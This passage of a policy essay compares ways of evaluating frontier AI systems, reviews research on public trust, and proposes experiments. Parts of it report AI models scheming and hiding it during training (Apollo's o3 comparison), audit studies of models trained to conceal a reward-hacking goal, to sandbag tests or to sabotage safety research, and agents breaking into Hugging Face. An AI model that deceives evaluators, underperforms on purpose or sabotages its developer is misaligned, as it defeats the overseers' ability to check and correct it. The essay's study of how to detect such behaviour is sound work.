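Some judgements, such as whether a classified threshold is sensible, need a person who can read everything. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres to assess the government's evaluation standards for frontier AI. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

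The proposal would take some time and money, and it would guard against pressure from developers but not from the government. The centres would be independent of developers, but they already work for the agencies whose tests they would be checking. A reviewer that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, would be freer to disagree, but, as Hickok noted, it has no role under the order. Whoever does the review, the public would benefit more if the reviewer could announce whether it agreed with the verdict, even if it had to keep its reasons secret.

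The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials could then keep the partners' names secret while outsiders judged whether the criteria made sense.

Evaluators can likewise publish a test's criteria and keep its questions private, as NIST does with its sealed images. AILuminate, which supplied AVERI's prompts, has 24,000 prompts covering 12 public hazard categories, with unused sets held in reserve to replace those that stop being useful. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity under an independent framework, while the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons runs AILuminate, so it had an obvious reason to publicise that result.

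Fingerprints would also help when an evaluator delays a full report or, like METR, describes what has been cut from one. If the evaluator fingerprints each paragraph of the full report before anyone edits it, the public version can show a fingerprint in place of each missing paragraph. Readers can count the cuts, and a regulator with the full text can confirm that nobody rewrote the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

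Readers of an audit also need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
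- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, which isn't feasible yet either, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, and want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. The signed records in *Attestable Audits* could help identify outdated findings, because any change to the model's weights would change its fingerprint.

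AVERI's pilot made only modest progress towards the higher levels. It protected the evaluator's questions, but AVERI saw only the model's answers, as an ordinary customer would. AAL-2 would also require information about the company's security, training and decisions. Secure hardware might eventually help provide some of this information. *Auditor in a box* suggests that an AI model in a sealed environment could repeatedly check a company's internal practices.

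### Faithful runs of the wrong test

The technical methods can all prove that someone ran a test as declared, but not that it was the right test. If Epoch AI had committed to FrontierMath's original answer key and run the test on secure hardware, the proof would have been valid even though errors affected 42% of the test. *Auditor in a box* similarly distinguishes securing the box from agreeing on what it should do, including what happens when it is wrong.

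A valid test can also examine the wrong version of a model. According to MINT Research, the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that a model may start scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, partway through training and then learn to hide it before release. Apollo compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time and a later one 87% of the time, so a certificate for one version would have been weak evidence of how the other behaved. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

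Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria instead of checking only the measures a company has chosen. Someone should then check the auditors' choices. An evaluator could show a random sample of its questions to outside experts, who would look for faulty answers, unrealistic tasks and cheating. The sample can't reveal a hazard that the evaluator never thought to test, which is another reason to publish the criteria.

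## What makes the public trust a safety verdict

Most people will never recompute a fingerprint or read an attestation from a secure chip. They will hear only that somebody has judged an AI system safe, and will have to decide whether to believe it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or body in question. An evaluator is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable, but people may trust an evaluator that has none of these qualities or distrust one that has all three. O'Neill therefore thinks the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and nobody else, rather than simply to trust more. For that, people need evidence they can assess.

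Trust in a safety verdict should therefore depend on the evaluator's record of false passes and false alarms. Persuading the public to trust a careless evaluator would be harmful, because patients would accept diagnostic systems they ought to refuse. Unwarranted distrust is also harmful if it leads someone with diabetes to decline an eye test that would have saved their sight.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that the public should know the risks and benefits of such systems rather than trust them broadly. It proposes that an independent, publicly funded body regularly publish safety results, much as is done with crash tests for cars.

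O'Neill doesn't think openness is enough, because large amounts of information that nobody can sort or assess may confuse people more than help them. She thinks the main threat to trust is deception, not secrecy.

### Inspection or authority

People may believe a verdict because somebody could check it. They rarely check it themselves, but they rely on academics, journalists or campaigners to complain if it is wrong. Critics of the withheld US framework assume something like this when they argue that nobody has grounds to believe a verdict based on secret criteria.

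Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, offer another explanation. They point out that most people don't choose to use AI. A bank or an employer uses it on them, often without their knowledge, and they could never assess every such system. What they trust or distrust is the whole arrangement of rules and enforcers around AI. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that this arrangement needs three things:

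- **Norms.** People must see that those who break the rules are punished, or the rules lose their force.
- **Power.** Skilled auditors must have the authority to stop a harmful system, and must themselves be subject to checks.
- **Shared meanings.** Auditors must agree on what evidence supports a word like "fair", so that a certificate has a definite meaning.

In *AI Oversight Is Not A Public Responsibility*, a SEN News article on the paper, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and medicines. People seldom worry about these because they trust a system that regulates them and punishes breaches. Knowles and Richards predict that explaining to the public how an AI works would lower trust by implying that the public must check it.

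This supports having a single evaluator, but not a fully confidential one. Knowles and Richards want regulation to be visible. They list hiding untrustworthy AI among the practices that damage trust, and they want regulators to announce when they have found a harmful system and withdrawn it. They also want a body of past decisions, similar to case law, that later auditors can cite. An evaluator that published neither its criteria nor its refusals could provide none of this. The comparison with medicines doesn't support full confidentiality either, since drug regulators publish many of their rules, approvals and recalls.

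The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but its predictions differ from those of the inspection account. If inspection matters most, people should trust the verdicts of an evaluator that publishes everything but cannot stop a release. They should not trust them much if authority matters most. The predictions are reversed for an evaluator that keeps its methods secret but often blocks products in public.

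### Experiments on openness

The best evidence on how openness affects trust comes from research on vaccine communication. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague, reassuring messages with open ones that described either a vaccine's good features or its drawbacks. The preregistered study had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

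Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Acceptance of a product and trust in the body that judges it can therefore move in opposite directions. If the same holds for AI, publishing a system's weaknesses would drive away some of the developer's customers but increase trust in the evaluator. A developer who controlled the text would then tend to remove the passages that most increase that trust. However, the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a message, not whether they later got vaccinated or still trusted the authorities after a year.

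A British trial in April 2021 found a smaller effect. Adults read either a message that tried to persuade them to get vaccinated or one that gave a balanced account of the evidence. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second experiment, on nuclear power, had similar results.

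Some vaccine-hesitant people also blame poor communication for their doubts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 of them. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that key information was missing, and 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. People are not always good judges of why they hold an opinion, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment. But it fits O'Neill's point that information has to be usable.

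Research on government in general offers less support for openness. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports two parallel series of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The paper attributes this difference to cultural values, such as how far people expect and accept inequalities of power. With only two countries, other explanations are hard to rule out.

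A later study by Grimmelikhuijsen, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), came closer to AI evaluation. Participants read about an algorithm involved in refusing a visa or in flagging someone for suspected welfare fraud. The study varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access did, though the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

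This does not fit the inspection account well, because the mere possibility of outside scrutiny had relatively little effect. It does not fit Knowles and Richards's prediction about explanations very well either, although a reason for one decision differs from a general account of how an AI works. An evaluator that wants ordinary people to believe it may gain more from stating its reasons clearly than from releasing its code.

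### Labels and seals

If people rely on authority, a certificate from an auditor should raise their trust even if they know nothing about the audit. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people chosen to match the census. A label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could settle worries about privacy more easily than those about how well the AI performed, which is usually the main issue in a safety evaluation.

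*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them.

If that is right, people trust a seal because they already trust its issuer. A new, unfamiliar evaluator would gain little from issuing certificates until it had built a reputation in some other way. The two studies used different labels and scenarios, so they don't necessarily conflict.

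Neither study shows that labels make people's trust more accurate. The participants couldn't tell a rigorous audit from a careless one, so a label from a careless auditor with a good reputation might have worked just as well. A confidential monopoly could exploit this. Lizzeri's profit-seeking certifier, which certifies every product whose seller pays, would benefit from a public that responds to seals.

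### Who Americans think should test AI

In polls, large majorities want somebody other than the developer to test AI systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025, in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. In June 2026, separate polls by AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Verasight asked about government review and publication (*AI Toplines*, 2026; *June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in September, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives details of the Quinnipiac sample.

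| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should test AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AIPI | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should companies have to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, or should review be voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
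| AIPI | The same | Should the government set safety standards and evaluate companies, or should companies do both themselves? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Support for making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89% |
| Verasight | The same | Support for making companies have those systems reviewed by independent evaluators before deployment | 89% |
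| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Support for making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |

None of these questions distinguishes centralised evaluation from evaluation by several bodies. "Independent experts" could mean either. The Gallup percentages add up to 157, so many people chose more than one answer and may want several kinds of evaluator. AIPI's questions offered only the government and the companies as answers, so people who preferred a private third party could not say so.

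The wording also affects the size of the majorities. Verasight gave respondents no neutral option and mentioned no drawbacks of publication, such as helping attackers. When AIPI described the government's pre-release testing along with arguments for and against it, 59% supported it, still a clear majority but much smaller than 89%, while 23% were opposed and 18% were unsure.

### Whom they trust to do it

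Americans have little trust in the companies that make or use AI. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI, and it later found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

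Americans trust the government only somewhat more. Two-thirds doubt that its policies will ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

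Many Americans want the government to review AI models but doubt that it will do the job well. These views are compatible if they consider the government a poor evaluator but the companies a worse one. Which part of the government does the work also matters. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 61% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 27% for the presidency, 20% for large technology companies and 9% for Congress. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the US framework covers, belongs to the Defense Department and might benefit from the military's reputation. The White House office to which the civilian testing centre now reports probably would not. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether it trusts either body to evaluate AI.

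Party loyalty also affects trust. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. In AIPI's poll, 65% of Republicans supported government testing, compared with 56% of Democrats. Who is president has little bearing on whether a test has a faulty answer key, so trust that shifts with elections is a poor guide to safety. Much of the country may doubt a single government evaluator at any given time. Several evaluators could each be credible to different people, but a public that believed only its own side's evaluator would be no better informed.

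Private evaluators have the added difficulty of needing rival companies to trust them. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics think METR's ties to Anthropic give competitors a reason to reject it as an evaluator.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI more than people in North America and Europe do. A government evaluator that works confidentially might therefore face less suspicion in Singapore than in the United States.

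These polls measure what people say they want. They don't show that publishing test results would raise trust, or that people would read them. The vaccine studies give reason for caution. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, a study based on interviews with German adults, concluded that people needed openness to trust the process, but that unsettling news about side effects also affected them strongly.

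### Early costs and late costs

Openness can lower trust at first because it exposes faults, such as the errors Epoch AI announced in FrontierMath. Disagreement between evaluators can have a similar effect. Someone who hears that three government institutes gave the same model different mathematics scores, but not why, might conclude that none of them can measure anything.

A calculation shows how much a clean record should raise trust in an evaluator, with and without secrecy. Suppose that 1% of the systems a careful evaluator passes are unsafe, compared with 10% for a careless one. An outsider initially thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be either type. Outsiders discover 20% of the unsafe systems that a secret evaluator passes, mainly through accidents, and 80% of those that an open evaluator passes. The evaluator passes 20 systems.

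| | Secret evaluator | Open evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful evaluator has no known false pass | 96% | 85% |
| Chance that a careless evaluator has no known false pass | 67% | 19% |
| Outsider's confidence that the evaluator is careful, after a clean record | 59% | 82% |
| The same, if the next system it passes proves unsafe | 13% | 31% |

Secrecy protects an evaluator's image, since even a careless evaluator that works in secret will probably issue 20 verdicts without a known failure. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence that it is careful, and a single known failure leaves little reason to believe its verdicts. An open evaluator is more likely to have a failure exposed early, but if it avoids one, its record justifies more confidence, and more of that confidence remains after a later failure.

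In practice, many people trust a closed institution more than its record warrants, and then lose more trust than one failure justifies. The calculation also leaves out anger at being deceived, which seems to matter. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, studied a laboratory game in which a partner broke the player's trust and then behaved well for several rounds. Trust recovered if the partner had only behaved badly, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also deceived the player, even after an apology and a promise to change. The stakes were small and the players were individuals, so the result may not carry over to institutions.

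Concealment can do great harm. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them the truth, and left them untreated even after an effective treatment existed. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the press exposed the study, and by how far they lived from its victims. The news was associated with more mistrust of medicine and fewer visits to doctors. They estimate that it reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. Tuskegee was a deliberate abuse of patients, so people would probably react less strongly to a hidden false pass in an AI safety evaluation.

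Disclosure can also seriously damage trust if it comes late. In November 2017 the drug company Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine could make a later infection worse in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. By then, more than 800,000 children in the Philippines had received it. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) compares surveys from before and after the announcement. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. The question was about vaccines in general, so one product's failure seems to have greatly reduced trust in the others too. A political scandal around the vaccine added to the damage, and the surveys can't separate its effect from that of the announcement.

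These cases suggest that an evaluator should disclose a fault before many people depend on its verdict. They don't show whether the public would trust one evaluator more than several. The vaccine experiments varied how open an authority was, and the label studies varied whether an AI system had a certificate. There seem to be no experiments that vary the number of AI evaluators and their openness separately, and none in which some evaluators are more accurate than others. Without the second kind, researchers can measure how much people trust a verdict but not whether they trust the right verdicts.

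## Studies that could settle the dispute

The evidence on finding mistakes, shared blind spots and incentives has much the same gap as the evidence on trust. Most of it, including the comparison of FrontierMath with Humanity's Last Exam, comes from evaluation arrangements that differ in several ways at once. Researchers could separate the causes by assigning arrangements at random and deciding in advance what counts as success.

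### What each side should predict

| Outcome | How to measure it | Prediction for one confidential evaluator | Prediction for several open evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | Share of unsafe systems approved, at equal rates of false alarms | Fewer, because developers cannot train to the test | Fewer, because outsiders catch what an evaluator misses |
| Error lifetime | Time from the introduction of a mistake to its correction, including mistakes nobody has corrected yet | No longer, if staff look for mistakes | Shorter, because more people look |
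| Between-evaluator variation | Spread in scores for the same system | Other evaluators' scores vary too much to be comparable | The spread is small, or exposes mistakes |
| Differences in error across groups | Gap between the best and worst results by language, country or skin type | No larger, because one body can collect more data | Smaller, because evaluators test different groups |
| Harm traced to disclosure | Attacks that use published details, compared with attacks on similar unpublished weaknesses | Publication causes serious harm | Publication causes little harm |
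| How well trust tracks safety | Trust in systems that later prove safe, minus trust in those that later prove unsafe | No smaller | Larger, because people can see the evaluator's record |

Studies that compare false passes need to do so at equal rates of false alarms, because an evaluator that rejects everything never issues a false pass. Studies that measure how long errors last need to include the mistakes that haven't been corrected. Suppose an evaluator introduces ten mistakes and corrects four of them, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 months, while six remain after two years. Counting only the corrected mistakes gives an average of five months, even though more than half of the ten have lasted at least two years.

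### Planting flaws

The most direct test would give evaluators systems whose flaws the researchers already know:

1. A separate group plants flaws in some systems, leaves others sound and posts a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer key.
2. It assigns each system at random to one closed team or to several open ones. The closed team works alone and reports only to the organisers. The open teams publish their methods and findings as they work, and outsiders may comment.
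3. Both arrangements get the same total working hours and computing power. Otherwise the open teams might win just by having more people.
4. Graders who don't know which arrangement produced a report compare it with the key.

If several open teams found more flaws than a single closed team, with no more false alarms, the result would favour plural, transparent evaluation. If the closed team did as well, secrecy would not have reduced its accuracy. But the two arrangements differ in both the number of teams and their openness, so a better experiment would add a single open team and several closed ones. It would also need many teams that swap arrangements between rounds, or it would mainly measure differences in skill.

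This design doesn't measure the main benefit of secrecy, which is that developers can't prepare for the test. In a second round, the organisers could measure it by giving the flaw-planters everything each arrangement had published and asking them to plant new flaws. If detection then fell much further for the open teams than for the others, that would show the value of secrecy.

### The existing prototype

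Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler version of such a study for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed could only send the model queries.

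The game showed that auditors can find a concealed flaw, but it could not compare ways of organising evaluation, because the teams differed in their access to the model, not in whether they published or worked with others. It tested only one model with one flaw, and included no sound model to check for false alarms. Even the finding about access is weak, because if one of four equally able teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

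Later experiments planted more flaws or added sound systems:

- For Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one group trained models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second group tried to pick them out from harmless decoys.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's usual checks would catch models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it.
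- Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a researcher sabotage some AI safety studies and carry out others honestly.
- Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted errors in models that predict how stroke patients will fare.

| Experiment | Flawed | Sound | Auditor | Result |
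|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 2 models | 3 models | One human team | Judged 1 of 5 correctly, and later 2 of 5 when allowed to train the models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 models | 2 models | One person with an AI agent | Judged all 5 correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models | None | An AI agent | Found the behaviour in 36% of runs by chatting, and 58% with the best tool |
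| Shenoy and colleagues | 12 studies | 10 studies | 25 people with AI help | Fully identified 17% of the flaws they encountered |
| Liu and Yang | 24 models | 8 models | GPT-6 Astra | Found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs |

The results range from near failure to near perfection, largely because the flaws differed. Liu and Yang's prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find them caught all 24. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% for models trained in one way and 22% for models trained in another. An experiment comparing evaluation arrangements should therefore plant several kinds of flaw without telling the evaluators which kinds to look for.

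The study of sabotaged research comes closest to testing plural evaluation, because three to six people audited each project separately. Together they fully identified 14 of the 33 planted flaws, or 42%. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the auditors had missed them independently, that many audits would have found nearly 60%. The auditors together found more flaws than a single auditor would have, but they missed many of the same ones. No auditor identified 16 of the flaws even partially. Reaching 42% in practice would also require someone to pick the correct diagnoses out of the reports, which contained many wrong ones.

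False alarms were common too. The team in Taylor and colleagues' study at first flagged all three sound models. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of real projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of alarms would be correct. Experiments in which half the systems are flawed make an alarm look far more informative than it would be in practice.

Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted flaw should show it reliably and otherwise remain as capable as the original. Even then, a narrowly trained flaw may leave traces that make it easier to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But a flaw designed to defeat auditors may be harder to find than an accidental one. These differences matter less for comparing arrangements, which would all face the same planted flaws, than for estimating how many flaws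 evaluators miss in real systems.

AI agents could make such experiments much cheaper. Human auditors can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results as nearly impossible. The paper's agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts on its own and 42% when many copies pooled their findings. Researchers could use agents to test whether sharing notes helps auditors find flaws, but they would learn little about incentives because an agent has no fees or career at stake.

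### How many flaws an experiment needs

Suppose one arrangement detects a share *p*₁ of the planted flaws and another detects *p*₂. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, each arrangement needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

flaws. To tell a 40% detection rate from a 60% rate, that is 7.85 × 0.48/0.04, or about 95 flaws per arrangement. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385. By the same formula, telling a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 sound systems per arrangement, while none of the experiments above had more than ten in total.

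The formula assumes that detections are independent. If each system contains *m* flaws and detections within a system have correlation *ρ*, the experiment needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many flaws. With five flaws per system and a correlation of 0.3, it needs 209 flaws instead of 95, spread over 42 systems. Liu and Yang applied the same correction to repeated runs. Their three runs on each model always agreed, so 72 runs gave no more information than 24 would have.

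Verdicts from the same team are also correlated. Even at a correlation of 0.05, 95 verdicts by one closed team would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. More verdicts from that team could never raise this figure above 20, so the organisers would need more teams as well as more flaws.

### Testing the same model blind

To measure how much results vary between evaluators, an organiser could send the same model to many evaluators without telling them what it was or how the others had scored it. Each would receive the model twice under different names. The gap between an evaluator's two scores would show how much its results vary by chance, and any further spread would come from differences between evaluators. In the governments' joint testing exercises, by contrast, the institutes shared much of the work.

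Evaluators can agree on a wrong score, so a study should include a few models with a planted weakness of known size. After a first round of tests, half of the evaluators could read each other's methods and logs and then test again. Openness would have helped if their scores moved towards the known size, but would have spread a mistake if they moved together towards a wrong one. If a single body's standard protocol came closer to the known size than the average of the other evaluators, that would be good evidence for centralised testing.

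Because there are few competent evaluators, a study could only roughly estimate how much their scores vary. If five evaluators produced scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. With 20 evaluators, the range would narrow to about 4 to 7 points.

### Releasing information in stages

An evaluator willing to publish its criteria or reports could release them in batches, in random order. Researchers would compare each batch before and after its release, using the unreleased batches to account for other changes. If corrections rose from one to four a month in the published batches and from one to two in the others, publication would account for about two of the three extra corrections a month. The Federal Reserve's stress tests don't allow this comparison, because the new rules on openness apply to all of its models at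 once.

The American testing centre could study the effects of early publication with little risk by using models that anyone can download. It could publish some assessments immediately and others after six months, choosing at random. If early publication led to quicker corrections without more misuse, that would favour openness. If developers improved only on the hazards described in the published reports, or if attackers concentrated on the published weaknesses, that would favour secrecy.

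Medical journals have already run randomised trials of one kind of openness, in which some reviewers of scientific papers knew that others would learn their names. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined such trials. The named reviewers' reports were slightly better, by 0.14 standard deviations, but their odds of recommending rejection were 44% lower. In one trial, reviewers received a paper with deliberate errors and noticed about two of them on average, with no significant difference between those who signed their reviews and those who stayed anonymous.

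Named AI evaluators might likewise hesitate to fail a powerful company's product. Publishing a reviewer's name is different from publishing a test's methods, but a trial of either should count false passes as well as corrections. In two other trials, adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations. This figure and the one for naming reviewers measure different things, but they suggest that adding someone with different expertise may help more than naming the existing reviewers.

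### Assigning and paying evaluators at random

A trial for AI could separately vary who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and how often someone checks their work, all of which the Gujarat experiment changed at once. Some developers would choose their evaluator, and others would be assigned one at random. Some would pay the evaluator directly, and others would pay through a common pool. The organisers would then repeat a random sample of the evaluations and publish a random half of the reports.

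Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, which could supply the repeat evaluations.

If evaluators chosen at random were accurate whether or not their reports were published, honest evaluation would require neither a monopoly nor public reports. If they were accurate only when their reports were public, the case for openness would be stronger. If private evaluators remained lenient under every arrangement, a single government body would look better, though it would need the same repeat checks. It would be better to start with hospital software or hiring tools, because there are many more of these than there are frontier models.

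### Varying the number of evaluators and their openness in surveys

A trust experiment could go further than existing ones by describing an AI medical tool and separately varying whether one body or three had tested it, whether the testers published their methods and results, and whether the testing was careful. Where the testers had published, participants could read the reports and any outside criticism. Otherwise, they would see only the verdict.

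The key outcome is how much more people trust careful evaluators than careless ones. Suppose people who see only verdicts give both kinds a trust score of 60 out of 100, while people who see the evidence give careful evaluators 65 and careless ones 40. Openness would then lower average trust from 60 to 52.5 but make people much better at judging which evaluators to believe. If seeing the evidence did not change the gap, publication would not help the public directly, and the case for it would have to rest on how experts use the evidence.

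Such surveys are cheap but need to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on average trust takes about 390 people in each of two groups, and detecting a change of that size in the gap takes about 3,100 people in all. Researchers would then need to ask people about real evaluators and compare the answers with later recalls and accidents, because a fictional tool has no safety record.

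### Obstacles

Only a few companies build frontier models, and one company's models are too alike to count as independent cases. Researchers can get a larger sample by using smaller models or versions from different stages of training, but the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

Disasters are too rare to serve as the main outcome. After 60 approvals without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 approvals under each arrangement. Studies that use near misses and planted flaws get results sooner, but an evaluator that is good at finding ordinary flaws may still miss the one that causes a catastrophe.

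Where outcomes are classified, a referee with a security clearance could run the planted-flaw test inside the government and publish only the numbers of systems tested, flaws detected and false alarms. The National Security Agency might object that even a detection rate helps adversaries. Combining results from several years or several kinds of flaw could reduce that risk.

If companies choose how their systems are evaluated, one kind of evaluation can look better than another even when it is no better at catching flaws. Suppose 2% of systems from careful developers are unsafe, compared with 10% from careless ones, and only the careful developers accept open evaluation. Even if both kinds of evaluator miss the same share of flaws, the open one will issue about a fifth as many false passes per system tested. Only random assignment, or a rule that applies to every company, removes this bias.

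Harm from disclosure is the hardest outcome to measure, because attackers don't say where they got their ideas. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can compare attempts to exploit a published weakness with attempts to exploit similar unpublished ones. It can't do this for a model that people have downloaded, and it may never learn that someone used a report to plan an attack elsewhere.

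### Records to start keeping now

Governments and companies need not wait for an experiment. Much of the later analysis will depend on information that nobody can reconstruct afterwards:

- Governments could register every evaluation when it begins, with the evaluator's name, who chose and paid it, its access and its right to publish.
- Evaluators could record the exact version of the model and the test, the results by language and group, and the probability they would put on a serious failure within a year. Later events would show whether a 5% risk really meant 5%.
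- The owner of each test could log when a mistake entered it, who found it, when somebody corrected it and which verdicts changed.
- Developers could keep dated records of incidents, near misses and attempted misuse, including cases too minor for the law to require a report, and link each one to the evaluation that had covered the model.
- Whoever publishes a report could log the date and the weaknesses it describes, so that researchers can look for a rise in attacks afterwards.
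- Governments could follow up on systems that evaluators rejected or delayed. If a similar system went on sale in another country without causing harm, the rejection may have been a false alarm.
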